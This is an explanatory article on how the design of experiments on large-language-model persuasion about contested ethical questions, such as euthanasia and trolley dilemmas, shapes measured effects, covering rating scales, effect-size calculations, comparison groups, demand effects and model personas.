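# Persuasion by large language models on contested ethical questions: how study design changes the measured effect

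## How studies of AI persuasion on ethical questions work

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns to produce written replies from a very large body of text. Psychologists, political scientists and computer scientists run experiments in which people discuss a disputed question with such a model and report their opinion before and after the conversation. Much of this work concerns politics. A smaller part concerns ethical questions, such as whether a doctor may end a dying patient's life on request, whether it is right to kill one person to save five, and how bad it is for a manager to promote a relative.

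The results are hard to reconcile. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 people and reported immediate shifts of up to 1.6 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary). *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested 266 people on controversial everyday topics and found that their opinions "barely shifted". In both experiments the model argued against the participant's starting view, so this does not explain the gap. But the studies used different questions, rating scales, comparison groups, conversation lengths and ways of summarising change, any of which can alter the measured effect.

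A contested ethical question is one about right and wrong on which informed people disagree. The usual examples are capital punishment, euthanasia, abortion and meat-eating, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021). Philosophers argue over how much of this disagreement is "radical", meaning that it would survive in the best conditions for inquiry that humans could hope for. An experiment requires only a question on which people who know the main facts still disagree, such as assisted dying. Pew Research Center (2026) reported that 34% of Americans consider it morally acceptable for patients to end their lives with a doctor's help, 35% consider it morally wrong, and 29% say it is not a moral issue.

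### One participant's path through an experiment

Ruth, an invented participant, signs up on a website that pays people to take part in research. Her study follows a common design, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used for political issues in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, but it asks about euthanasia instead. She passes a short writing test, reads in the consent form that she may talk to an AI model, and gives her age and other details.

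Ruth then gives her first rating. She reads the statement "It is morally acceptable for a doctor to end the life of a terminally ill patient who asks for it" and marks her agreement as 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. This number is her stance, and each step on the scale is one percentage point (pp). She can explain her answer in a text box.

The researchers have already made several choices. They could have used a seven- or nine-point scale, or taken the first rating days earlier so that Ruth would be less likely to remember it. They could also have avoided asking about euthanasia directly. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave people 20 moral dilemmas a week before the conversation and calculated two scores from the answers, one for a leaning towards moral rules and one for a leaning towards the best overall consequences. Ruth's scale also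 has no point that suits the 29% in the Pew survey who do not see a moral issue, so some of them might mark 50 and others 100.

Next, software randomly assigns Ruth to either a persuasive conversation or a comparison group, whose change in views the researchers will compare with the persuaded group's. Because assignment is random, the groups differ at the start only by chance, so a later difference larger than chance would produce must come from what happened to them in the experiment. The comparison group's task varies considerably between studies. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, another experiment on political issues, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had the comparison group chat with ChatGPT about a neutral topic. In the second of their two experiments, Lyu and colleagues had it answer the same dilemmas with no chat. Jiang and colleagues had it read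 a written statement opposing the participant's view, which is itself an attempt at persuasion.

In a between-subjects design, each participant is in only one group, and the researchers compare different people. In a within-subjects design, every participant goes through all the conditions, and the researchers compare each person's results across them. Teng and colleagues used a within-subjects design, giving each person four persuasive conversations and four neutral ones. This design removes stable differences between people from the comparison, so a study needs fewer participants, but one conversation can affect how a participant responds to the next.

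Ruth is in the persuasion group. Before she types anything, the model receives a set of instructions called a system prompt. The prompt may contain a persona, which is a role, identity or moral outlook for the model to adopt. Lyu and colleagues wrote one persona based on moral rules and another based on consequences. The prompt may also contain a goal, such as raising agreement with the statement, and a method for reaching it. The researchers can set the same goal for everyone or make it depend on each participant's first rating, so that the model argues for euthanasia with Ruth and against it with someone who marked 80. They can also include Ruth's rating and written reasons in the prompt. Ruth knows that she is talking to a machine, but she can't see its instructions.

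The conversation is usually short. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 political experiments, participants had to complete two turns and could take up to ten. On average, they took seven turns and nine minutes. Jiang and colleagues required at least ten minutes and five messages. Some studies have no conversation and show participants a finished transcript.

Ruth then sees the same statement again and marks 52. She may also rate how persuasive the model was, but that is a separate measurement. Chockkalingam, Hossein Alavi and colleagues (2025), in *Should I go vegan*, found that GPT-4 came across as more persuasive than human persuaders in dialogues about everyday dilemmas. Such impressions need not match any change of opinion. In the study by Teng and colleagues, participants rated the persuading and neutral chatbots about equally convincing, though only the persuading one changed their moral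 ratings.

Ruth has moved by 12 points. Nobody can tell how many of those points she owes to the conversation, because nobody knows what she would have marked without it. The researchers can answer the question only for groups. Say that both groups averaged 47 at the start, and that afterwards the persuasion group averages 57 and the comparison group 50. Then

measured effect = 57 − 50 = 7 pp.

The persuasion group rose by 10 points, but the comparison group rose by 3 with no persuasion, perhaps because people reconsidered or moved the slider carelessly. Without a comparison group, the researchers would have reported an effect of 10 points instead of 7. With random assignment, researchers can also skip the first rating, as Lyu and colleagues did in their second experiment, though including it makes the estimate more precise.

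Researchers can reasonably analyze the same data in many ways, and someone who tries several can pick the most striking result. Preregistration guards against this by having researchers publicly file their design and planned analysis before they collect data. They can still change the plan, but readers can see that they did. Lyu and colleagues, for example, reported that they switched to a different analysis because the one they had registered did not fit their data.

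Most experiments end here, with a debriefing that explains their purpose. A few teams invite participants back for a follow-up rating. Lyu and colleagues waited two weeks, and Hackenburg and colleagues waited a month in one of their 2025 experiments. If Ruth marks 47 in the follow-up, part of the change in her rating has faded.

### What a changed rating can mean

Ruth's move from 40 to 52 has at least three possible explanations. The model pointed out that patients may already refuse treatment that keeps them alive, and this may have convinced her that asking for a lethal drug is not so different. She may instead have deferred to the model because she found the question hard and assumed the model knew better, without being convinced by anything it wrote. Or she may have changed her rating without changing her view, for instance because she guessed that the researchers hoped her rating would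 change (a demand effect). Studies of AI persuasion usually record only the rating, which looks the same in all three cases.

Pressure to agree can have opposite effects on what people say and what they come to think, a problem psychologists met long before chatbots. Kelman (2006), in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, described a 1950s experiment in which schoolchildren heard a message about comic books that went against their own opinion and then wrote essays. Children under strong pressure to support the message conformed most in their essays, but children with more freedom changed their opinions most on a later questionnaire.

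Kelman distinguished compliance (accepting influence to win approval or a reward), identification (accepting it for the sake of a relationship with the source) and internalization (accepting it because it fits one's own values). To test this scheme, Kelman played Black college freshmen one of four recorded interviews about the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling on school segregation. The recordings presented the speaker as having power over rewards, as attractive, as credible, or as none of these. The students then filled in questionnaires under different conditions. When the speaker had power over rewards, attitude change appeared only if the speaker could see the answers. When the speaker was credible, it appeared even if the speaker could not see the answers and the students no longer had the speaker in mind.

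Lyu and colleagues draw on this tradition. They found that participants' moral leanings were still shifted after two weeks and concluded that people had internalized the model's arguments. The follow-up does make a passing wish to agree with the chatbot a less likely explanation, but it is weaker evidence against the others. The same researchers were still collecting the answers, and Kelman's experiment tested for compliance by changing who could see an answer, not by letting time pass. A view adopted out of deference can also last two weeks.

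Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, studied deference to moral advice by asking participants whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five people. Before answering, participants read a short piece of advice for or against pushing. The advice came with or without an argument and was attributed to either ChatGPT or an unnamed "moral advisor". The preregistered analysis covered the 1,269 participants who could afterwards identify both the advisor and the advice.

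| Source and form of the advice | Judged pushing right after advice to push | Judged pushing right after advice not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without argument | 78% | 19% |

The advice made a very large difference, but adding an argument made no detectable difference. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find dilemmas uncomfortable and welcome any way out. If the reasons had caused most of the effect, removing them should have shrunk the gap between the two columns. However, the arguments were a few sentences long, participants could not question them, and anyone can supply the reason "five lives count for more than one" without help. Because nobody gave a judgment before reading the advice, the figures also cannot distinguish deference from a mere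 willingness to answer as advised. They show that a big effect can arise without stated reasons, but not whether a ten-minute conversation works the same way.

Ruth's own explanation of why she changed her mind may be unreliable. Among people who followed the advice, those who believed it came from ChatGPT rated it as more plausible than those who believed it came from a moral advisor, although the wording was identical. Krügel and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people construct their justifications afterwards. Researchers can get better evidence by changing the study design. They can keep the recommendation fixed and vary the reasons, vary who can see the answer, or check whether the change spreads to related questions. The last approach draws on another of Kelman's experiments, in which attitudes formed by appeal to people's own values carried over more readily to other issues.

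### Ethical questions and policy questions

Ruth rated a moral statement, not a policy statement such as "The government should legalise euthanasia", and her answers to the two could differ. She could think euthanasia wrong and still not want the law to forbid it. She could also think it acceptable in principle but oppose legalisation because she expects relatives to put pressure on the old and the sick. The two judgments also differ in American polls. In a 2024 Gallup survey, 66% wanted the law to let doctors help terminally ill patients in severe pain end their lives, but only a slim majority judged such measures morally acceptable (Aleteia, *Gallup finds high support for euthanasia in US*, 2024).

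A policy item tends to mix moral disagreement with disagreement about facts, such as what a law would do and whether its safeguards would hold. Ethical questions can also involve factual disagreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, moral disputes often have their roots in non-moral beliefs, as when people differ over the death penalty because they differ over its effects. But policy items usually involve more factual disagreement, so a model can change a person's rating by supplying a new fact without changing their moral view.

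A model can change how people reason about moral dilemmas without changing their views on policy. In the second experiment of Lyu and colleagues, 274 Americans worked through dilemmas with a rule-minded model, with a consequence-minded model or alone, and then rated 11 proposed policies, one of which would legalise euthanasia and assisted dying. The consequence-minded model strengthened people's leaning towards consequences by about two-thirds of a standard deviation compared with those who worked alone, but this shift did not carry over to their ratings of any of the 11 policies. Lyu and colleagues had predicted this because two people can both care only about outcomes and still expect opposite outcomes from the same law.

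The rule-minded model did lower agreement with legal euthanasia indirectly, by strengthening participants' leaning towards rules. The estimated drop was 0.22 points on a seven-point scale, and the margin of error narrowly excluded zero. The model also lowered agreement with proposals as different as government surveillance and restrictions on gun ownership. Lyu and colleagues suggest this happened because every item described a *new* policy, and people who are wary of doing wrong prefer to leave things as they are. If so, participants' answers about euthanasia partly reflect their attitudes to change.

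The largest experiments on AI persuasion are political. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 participants and covered 707 political issues, and no ethical study comes near that size. Applying their findings to ethical questions is partly justified, since the procedure and often the models are the same. But the instruction that worked best in those experiments was to supply facts and evidence, which should help less when two people agree on the facts and differ over how much a patient's own wishes should count. People may also be less willing to change moral convictions than views on policy, and may distrust a machine that has no feelings. However, Lyu and colleagues point to research in which people are less likely to suspect a machine of having hidden motives, which could make them more open to its moral arguments. Because these differences could make the effect larger or smaller,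 a percentage-point estimate from a political study cannot simply be applied to an ethical one. Political experiments are a safer guide to which design choices are worth testing.

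## How outcome measures and comparison groups set the size of an effect

Say that a study like Ruth's finds a measured effect of 5 pp. If participants rated the statement both before and after, the researchers can get this figure by subtracting one change from another:

raw shift = (persuasion group after − before) − (comparison group after − before)

The raw shift is measured in points on the scale participants used, so it is easy to picture but hard to compare with a shift on a different scale, such as half a point on a seven-point scale. Researchers therefore often divide it by a standard deviation (SD) and call the result Cohen's d. When every participant gives two ratings, there is more than one SD they could divide by.

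### Three values of d for the same 5 points

They can divide by the SD of the first ratings, which describes how far apart people's opinions were before anyone tried to change them:

d (baseline) = raw shift ÷ SD of the first ratings

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) pools experiments on programming. For studies with a control group and measurements before and after the treatment, it divides the effect by the standard deviation of the pre-treatment scores. The treatment cannot affect those scores, so the divisor stays more consistent from study to study.

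They can also work out how much each person changed and divide by the SD of those changes:

d (changes) = raw shift ÷ SD of the changes

The effect size d_z is the average change in participants' opinions divided by the standard deviation of those changes. *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science* describes it as a signal-to-noise measure. It can be large when everyone's opinion shifts by a similar amount, even a small one. If every participant moved by between 4 and 6 points, d_z would be about 5 or higher.

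The SD of the changes depends on r, the correlation between the first and second ratings:

SD of the changes = √(SD₁² + SD₂² − 2 × r × SD₁ × SD₂)

Suppose the ratings have an SD of 25 on both occasions and r is 0.8. The SD of the changes is then √(625 + 625 − 1,000), or about 15.8. The 5-point shift gives d (baseline) = 5 ÷ 25 = 0.20 and d (changes) = 5 ÷ 15.8 ≈ 0.32. When the spread of ratings stays the same, the two values are equal at r = 0.5, and d (changes) is larger when r is higher. At r = 0.9, d (changes) is about 0.45. Anything that helps people repeat their earlier ratings, such as showing them their first answer, can therefore raise d (changes).

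Analysts can also underestimate an effect by guessing r too low. *The effect of acupuncture on blood glucose control*, a commentary on a medical review, criticises the reviewers for apparently assuming that r was zero. In the example, that assumption would raise the SD of the changes to 35.4 and lower d to 0.14.

If the researchers look only at participants who began firmly opposed to euthanasia, say between 5 and 33 on the scale, the first ratings will be closer together and might have an SD of only 8. If these participants also moved by 5 points, d (baseline) is 5 ÷ 8, or about 0.63. Their d is larger because the SD is smaller, even though they moved no further than the other participants.

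Each of these numbers can be appropriate, depending on the research question. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, argues that some research questions in psychology are about change within a person, and that an effect size that includes the correlation best summarises the result in those cases. Whether a conversation changes someone's mind seems to be such a question. But this correlation also depends on how soon the second rating follows the first and how many items the scale has, so two studies can differ in d (changes) because of their questionnaires alone. The baseline version from a full sample is safer for comparing studies.

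Researchers call an effect size Cohen's d regardless of how they calculated it, according to *A Bayesian Approach to Estimating Effect Sizes in Educational Research* (2025). Readers therefore can't compare a figure such as the 1.6 SD that Teng and colleagues reported with others unless they know which SD it was divided by. They can sometimes work this out from a published test statistic, because d (changes) equals t ÷ √n when t comes from a test on paired ratings. With 100 participants and t = 3.2, for example, d (changes) is 0.32.

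### Scales, thresholds and subgroups

The effect in one political experiment looks very different depending on the unit used to report it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had some American voters hold one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, in which the model argued against their position. Others chatted about their impressions of autumn. The persuasive conversation moved opinion by 0.36 SD, or 0.49 points on a five-point scale, which is about 12% of the four-point distance between its ends. When the researchers treated one of their three questions, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as a vote, the effect was 21 percentage points.

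The change in the vote looks so large because of where the scale was divided. Velez and colleagues counted "support" as a vote in favour and every other answer, including neutral, as a vote against, so a person who moved one step, from neutral to mild support, switched their vote. If most people had started at the far end of the scale, the same average movement would have changed far fewer votes.

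Even an effect in raw points depends on which participants the researchers count. In the 2025 political experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, the average effect was 9.4 pp among all participants and 15.2 pp among those who initially disagreed with the model's side, who also had more room to move. *AI out-persuades expert humans*, also by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports an average effect of about 14 pp in its first two studies, and also that 48% of initial opponents supported the AI's stance after talking to it. To turn that 48% into an effect, one would have to subtract the share of opponents who would have switched anyway.

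### Four comparison groups

In this example with invented numbers, the average in Ruth's persuasion group rose from 47 to 57. The table compares that 57 with the final averages of four comparison groups that also started at 47.

| Comparison group | Average afterwards | Measured effect | What the effect includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conversation | 50 | 7 pp | Talking to a chatbot, thinking about euthanasia, hearing one side argued |
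| Chat on an unrelated topic | 51 | 6 pp | Thinking about euthanasia, hearing one side argued |
| Neutral discussion of euthanasia | 53 | 4 pp | Hearing one side argued |
| Persuasion against euthanasia | 45 | 12 pp | Hearing one side argued, plus the pull of the other side |

The persuasion group did the same thing in every row. If the researchers can also choose either SD from the earlier example, 25 or 15.8, the effect they report can range from 0.16 to 0.76.

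Comparison with a control group that has no conversation removes changes in ratings that would have happened anyway, including regression to the mean, in which unusually high or low first ratings drift back towards the average. But it does not match the groups for time or effort. Also, only participants in the conversation group can quit partway through a conversation, so the people who finish may differ between the groups.

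A chat on an unrelated topic deals with those problems and with any goodwill or boredom from talking to a machine. It is now the usual choice in large political experiments. Its weakness is that the comparison group spends ten minutes discussing autumn or recycling while the persuasion group spends them on the disputed question. Ruth might remember how her grandmother died and move by several points without the model's arguments. This matters a good deal for ethical questions because many people have never had to work out what they think about them.

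To hold constant the effect of thinking about a question, a study has to compare persuasion with a neutral discussion of the same question or with persuasion in the opposite direction. Velez and colleagues used a neutral discussion in a side experiment. They paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either presented it favourably or weighed its pros and cons evenly. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.17 SD, less than half the effect of their basic-income conversation, which they compared with the chat about autumn. The stricter comparison may explain part of the gap, but the topic and the instructions differed too. Results can also vary widely when the topic and the type of comparison group stay the same. When the team tested persuasive conversations about basic income on a separate online sample, again against an unrelated chat, the effects were 0.56 and 0.82 SD,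 depending on the model.

A neutral discussion may itself change opinions. Someone who has heard only the case against euthanasia, for example, may shift their view after hearing the case for it in a balanced discussion. Researchers who use such a discussion as the control subtract that shift from the measured effect of persuasion. This is appropriate for measuring what one-sided argument adds, but not for measuring the total effect of the conversation.

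Some studies give the comparison group the same topic in a different medium. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which covers public policy, finance and health, the baseline group read information on flip cards instead of chatting, and the cards, like the chatbot, were one-sided. Jiang and colleagues' written statement against the participant's view serves a similar purpose. An effect near zero in such a study would mean that the chatbot persuades no better than a page of text, though both may still change people's views.

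When the comparison group is persuaded in the opposite direction, both groups think about the same question and face the same kind of pressure. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes a political study with this design, in which Rand, Pennycook and colleagues randomly assigned voters to a chatbot that promoted one presidential candidate or the other. More than 2,000 people took part in the American experiment, and after about six minutes the chatbot for Kamala Harris had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. But the gap between two such groups is the sum of two effects. In the table, the model arguing for euthanasia left people 4 points above the neutral group, and the model arguing against it left them 8 points below. Halving the 12-point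 gap gives 6, which is wrong for both models. Adding a neutral group would show how much each side contributed.

Other studies compare the model with human persuaders, and readers can easily mistake the difference between the two for the model's own effect. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found a difference of 0.02 SD between models and humans, too small to distinguish from zero. The models did about as well as people, which doesn't mean that they persuaded nobody. None of the seven studies reported a standardised effect, so Hölbling and colleagues had to calculate one for each from outcomes as different as attitude change on a five-point scale, policy support on a 101-point scale and the share of people who followed advice.

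### Demand effects

A demand effect occurs when participants guess what the researchers want and let that guess change their answers. Persuasion experiments make the guess easy. In the basic-income study, participants rated the persuasive chat 1.55 SD higher than the chat about autumn on whether it was trying to persuade them. Random assignment does not prevent demand effects, because only the persuasion group sees an obvious attempt to persuade. Having chatbots argue opposite sides to different groups does not prevent them either, because participants in each group can oblige the researchers by shifting their answers toward the side their chatbot argued.

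The simplest way to check whether participants have guessed a study's purpose is to ask them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), a writing assistant slanted its suggestions for or against social media. Most participants thought the researchers were studying opinions about social media or the use of writing assistants, and most were unaware of the slant. This is reassuring for studies of covert influence, but almost anyone would recognize the purpose of a chatbot that argues with them for ten minutes.

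When participants can easily guess a study's purpose, researchers need other evidence that the answers aren't just attempts to please. In the field experiment reported in *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), 73% of respondents named the effect of such creators on political attitudes as one likely purpose of the study. The researchers reasoned that people eager to look good would also exaggerate how often they voted or protested, and found no such exaggeration. They also used official records to identify the 28% of participants who said they had voted but had not. One group's policy views moved to the left even though its members did not see the content as political, so the shift is hard to explain as an attempt to please the researchers.

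The most direct way to test for demand effects is to tell a random subset of participants the hypothesis and see whether their answers change. Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) did this with 2,252 Americans in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*. In one experiment, participants faced a moral dilemma: they imagined being a vet who infects animals with deadly diseases in research that will probably save more animals later, and decided whether to quit. Some were told that the researchers expected people to be more likely to quit than they normally would, some were told the opposite, and the rest were not given a hypothesis.

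| What participants read | Thought the researchers predicted quitting | Chose to quit |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers expect more quitting | 85% | 58% |
| Nothing | 61% | 55% |
| Researchers expect less quitting | 32% | 53% |

The information changed people's guesses a great deal but hardly changed their moral judgments. The differences in the last column are small enough to be due to chance. Another of the experiments was more like a persuasion study, because people gave ratings on a 100-point scale before and after a treatment. The researchers said the pictures used as the treatment would make people feel warmer or colder towards their own political side, but the pictures flashed by too fast to have much effect. Average ratings moved by less than a fifth of a point in every group.

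Woodley and colleagues could not rule out a demand effect of 0.2 SD from the dilemma experiment alone, but they could rule out one larger than that by pooling all three experiments. A demand effect of 0.2 SD could explain only part of the 0.36 SD in the basic-income study, but all of the hypothetical 5-point shift, which equals 0.20 SD.

It is also unclear whether the limit applies to chatbots, because nobody in Woodley and colleagues' experiments had a conversation. Woodley and colleagues told participants what the researchers expected but put no pressure on them. In earlier work that they review, de Quidt and colleagues gave people similar mild hints in 11 economic games and found no significant effect in nine. When de Quidt and colleagues told people that a certain choice would do the researchers a favour, behaviour shifted by 0.23 to 1.06 SD, although a later team found small and inconsistent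 effects from such requests on other tasks. A chatbot that repeatedly urges someone to agree may be more like a request than a hint. Researchers could test whether the limit applies by telling half of a persuasion group that they expect the chatbot to fail.

### Opinions and actions

People are less likely to sign their name or give away money just to be obliging than they are to move a slider, because signing and giving require more of them. These actions are also often what researchers care about.

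In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured both opinions and actions in two political experiments with 14,779 British adults. Each participant either talked with a model about a real petition, on a subject like nuclear weapons, facial recognition or the suffering of mother pigs, or had a neutral chat about something like recycling. The researchers counted people as signing only if they opened a separate page, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition.

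The persuasive conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second, where support for the petition rose by only 0.15 standard deviations (SD). The SD of a yes-or-no outcome cannot exceed 50 points, so the 19.7-point rise is at least 0.39 SD, more than twice the effect on opinion. The instructions probably contributed to this gap, because they told the model to get a signature rather than to change a view.

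Hackenburg and colleagues then checked whether the conditions that moved opinion most also produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Neither correlation differed detectably from zero. In the first experiment, telling the model to give information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for other prompts, but the effects on signing were 12 and 13 percentage points, respectively.

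These correlations come from so few points that they could have missed a moderate link. A rough calculation puts the margin of error at about −0.5 to 0.5 for the 15 conditions and about −0.6 to 0.8 for the eight strategies. The correlations also compare conditions rather than people, so the individuals who changed their minds may still have been the ones who signed. However, the result does undermine the habit of picking the most persuasive model or prompt from opinion ratings and assuming that it will also be the best at getting people to act.

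Exploratory analyses suggest why the effects on opinion and on signing might differ. Opinion moved mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who already did. The same could easily happen with ethical questions. Someone who rates their agreement with "It is wrong to keep pigs in cages" at 95 out of 100 has almost no room to move up the scale, but may still sign a petition or stop buying pork. A study that measures only opinion would show almost no effect on that person.

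The measured effect also depends on which action the researchers pick. In the first petition experiment, the same conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points but donations to the petition's sponsor by only 4.9% of the participant's bonus. They also added 2.3 clicks, out of a possible 100, in a tedious task that earned money for the sponsor, but that effect was no longer significant when the researchers excluded a petition on child poverty.

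The last experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans* measured charitable giving. It gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus each, any part of which they could donate to Save the Children. Before deciding, they had a text conversation with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a text conversation with one of 18 professional canvassers, or a neutral chat with an AI. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity. Claude was instructed to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. Participants did not know whether their partner was a person or a machine.

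| Comparison | Difference in the share of the £1 donated | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI against neutral chat | 21.3 pp | 16.6 to 26.0 |
| Canvassers against neutral chat | 6.6 pp | 1.5 to 11.6 |
| AI against canvassers | 14.7 pp | 11.3 to 18.1 |

One percentage point here is one penny per participant. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers, but the canvassers' effect is so uncertain that the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about two to more than ten. The direct comparison between the AI and the canvassers is more precise. It is also better controlled, because both talked about Save the Children and the neutral group did not. Some of the 21.3 pp difference from the neutral group may come from spending ten minutes thinking about children in need, but that would not explain the AI's lead over the canvassers.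 Most of that lead came from larger gifts. The AI raised the share of people who gave anything by 6.0 pp over the canvassers, and the average gift among donors by 12.9 pp.

A demand effect of the size that Woodley and colleagues looked for would not explain these donations. In one of their experiments, people divided a dollar between themselves and a stranger, and learning that the researchers expected generosity raised gifts by 3.4 cents, with a margin of error from −1 to 8 cents. But the canvassers and the AI openly asked for money, and people often give when asked, even if their beliefs haven't changed. The effect on giving was no longer detectable when participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months later. A same-day donation is therefore good evidence that a conversation changed what people did, but weak evidence that it changed what they think they owe to strangers.

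## The role and moral framework given to the model

Two studies with the same rating scale and comparison group can still measure different effects because they gave the model different personas. Researchers use "persona" to mean at least four things. The table shows what each could mean in Ruth's conversation about euthanasia.

| Kind of persona | What it could be for Ruth |
|---|---|
| Moral framework | The model judges every case by moral rules, or by consequences |
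| Conversational role | The model argues one side, questions her reasons, or only supplies information |
| Claimed identity | Ruth reads that her advisor is ChatGPT, or a philosopher |
| Social profile | The model writes as a 60-year-old conservative from Brazil |

Researchers can change the model's claimed identity without changing the text of the conversation. A moral framework changes the model's verdicts, and a conversational role can stop the model from giving verdicts at all. If researchers change two of these factors at once, they can't tell which one changed participants' views.

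### Rules against consequences

In both of their experiments, Lyu and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o either deontological principles, which forbid certain acts whatever good they would do, or utilitarian principles, which favour whatever produces the most well-being overall. Participants discussed 20 dilemmas with the model, one at a time. After each discussion, they decided on their own whether the action described was appropriate. They averaged two to three exchanges per dilemma, or about 50 per person.

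Someone who approves of killing one person to save five may want to save as many lives as possible, or may not mind harm very much. Counting approvals cannot distinguish these motives, so Lyu and colleagues used process dissociation, which the psychologists Conway and Gawronski applied to moral dilemmas in 2013. The method requires two kinds of dilemma. In the ten incongruent dilemmas, a harmful act leads to the better outcome, so rules count against it but consequences favor it. In the ten congruent dilemmas, a similar act does too little good to justify the harm, so both rules and consequences count against it.

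The method treats each answer as if the person followed consequences with probability U and, failing that, followed the rule against harm with probability D. In a congruent dilemma, either route leads the person to reject the harm. In an incongruent dilemma, only the rule does:

P(reject harm, congruent) = U + (1 − U) × D

P(reject harm, incongruent) = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting one line from the other gives U, and D follows from it:

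U = P(reject harm, congruent) − P(reject harm, incongruent)

D = P(reject harm, incongruent) ÷ (1 − U)

Suppose two invented participants, Ruth and Sam, each judge ten congruent and ten incongruent dilemmas. Ruth rejects the harm in nine congruent dilemmas and four incongruent ones, so her U is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and her D is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Sam also rejects the harm in four incongruent dilemmas but in only five congruent ones, so his U is 0.1 and his D is 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.44. A count based on the incongruent dilemmas alone would give them the same score, although Sam often accepts harm that does little good.

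The two scores come from the same 20 answers, so they are not independent. If Ruth approves of the harm in one more incongruent dilemma, her U rises to 0.6 and her D falls to 0.75. D cannot be calculated when U is 1, because the formula would divide by zero. Lyu and colleagues therefore excluded five people who had given entirely utilitarian answers, one from their first experiment and four from their second.

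In the first experiment, 124 people answered the dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the two models a week later, and answered them alone again two weeks after that. The table shows the difference between the two groups as Cohen's d. A positive value means a group leaned further towards its own model's principles than the other group did, except in the top row, where neither group had used a model yet.

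| When people answered | Leaning towards rules | Leaning towards consequences |
|---|---|---|
| A week before the discussions | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| During the discussions | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Two weeks later | 0.53 | 0.73 |

A gap between two persuaded groups can combine the effects of both models, but here most of the gap on each measure came from one model. The leaning towards rules rose by 0.83 units in the group with the rule-minded model and hardly changed in the other group. The leaning towards consequences rose by 0.84 units in the group with the consequence-minded model, with no detectable change in the other group.

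In the second experiment, by contrast, the rule-minded model strengthened people's leaning towards rules by 0.77 SD and weakened their leaning towards consequences by 0.75 SD, compared with people who worked alone. The consequence-minded model strengthened the leaning towards consequences, so the two models' groups ended up about 1.3 SD apart on it, nearly twice as far as either model moved people by itself.

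### What remained after two weeks

The claim by Lyu and colleagues that people internalized the model's arguments has another difficulty besides deference, which is that participants judged the same 20 dilemmas they had discussed. Someone who adopted the model's verdict on each one, without accepting any general principle, would get the same scores as a convinced utilitarian. Part of the shift would also last if that person remembered some of the verdicts two weeks later. Lyu and colleagues consider two weeks long enough to limit the effect of memory, but people may remember a verdict they argued over better than an answer they ticked once. Giving participants 20 new dilemmas at the follow-up would have tested whether they had learned a general way of judging or only the answers to the original dilemmas.

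The effects also faded more than the abstract's phrase "only slight decay" suggests. The gap in the leaning towards rules shrank by about two-fifths, and the gap in the leaning towards consequences by about a quarter. Lyu and colleagues infer that utilitarian shifts are more stable, because only the rule-minded group's decline was statistically significant. But the two declines were similar, at 0.23 and 0.16 units, and a significant result for only one of them does not show that they differ.

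The first experiment had no group that answered the dilemmas three times without a model. This weakens claims about one group's change over time, such as the claim about stability, because people might drift in one direction just from repeating the exercise. It does not undermine the gap between the two groups, since random assignment made them comparable and repetition should affect both alike.

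Lyu and colleagues recruited 160 people, 34 of whom did not complete all three rounds. Participants did not learn which model they would talk to until the second round, so those who left earlier could not have biased the comparison. Those who left later could have, for instance if people who disliked being lectured about rules were less willing to come back. The final groups were similar in size, at 60 and 64, but they could still have lost different kinds of people.

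An effect that spread from dilemmas to real policies would be better evidence of internalization. In the second experiment, the rule-minded model appeared to lower agreement with ten of the 11 proposed policies and willingness to vote for each of the 11. Agreement fell most for abortion rights (0.52 points on a seven-point scale), mandatory vaccination (0.44) and compulsory organ donation (0.43).

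These are indirect effects from a mediation analysis, which multiplies two estimates. For abortion, the rule-minded model raised the leaning towards rules by 0.63 units, and each extra unit was associated with about 0.83 points less agreement, so the indirect effect is 0.63 × −0.83 ≈ −0.52. Random assignment supports a causal reading of the first estimate, but the second comes from comparing people who happened to have stronger or weaker leanings. If religious participants, for example, tend both to lean towards rules and to oppose abortion, the analysis could show a drop in agreement even if the conversations changed nobody's view of abortion.

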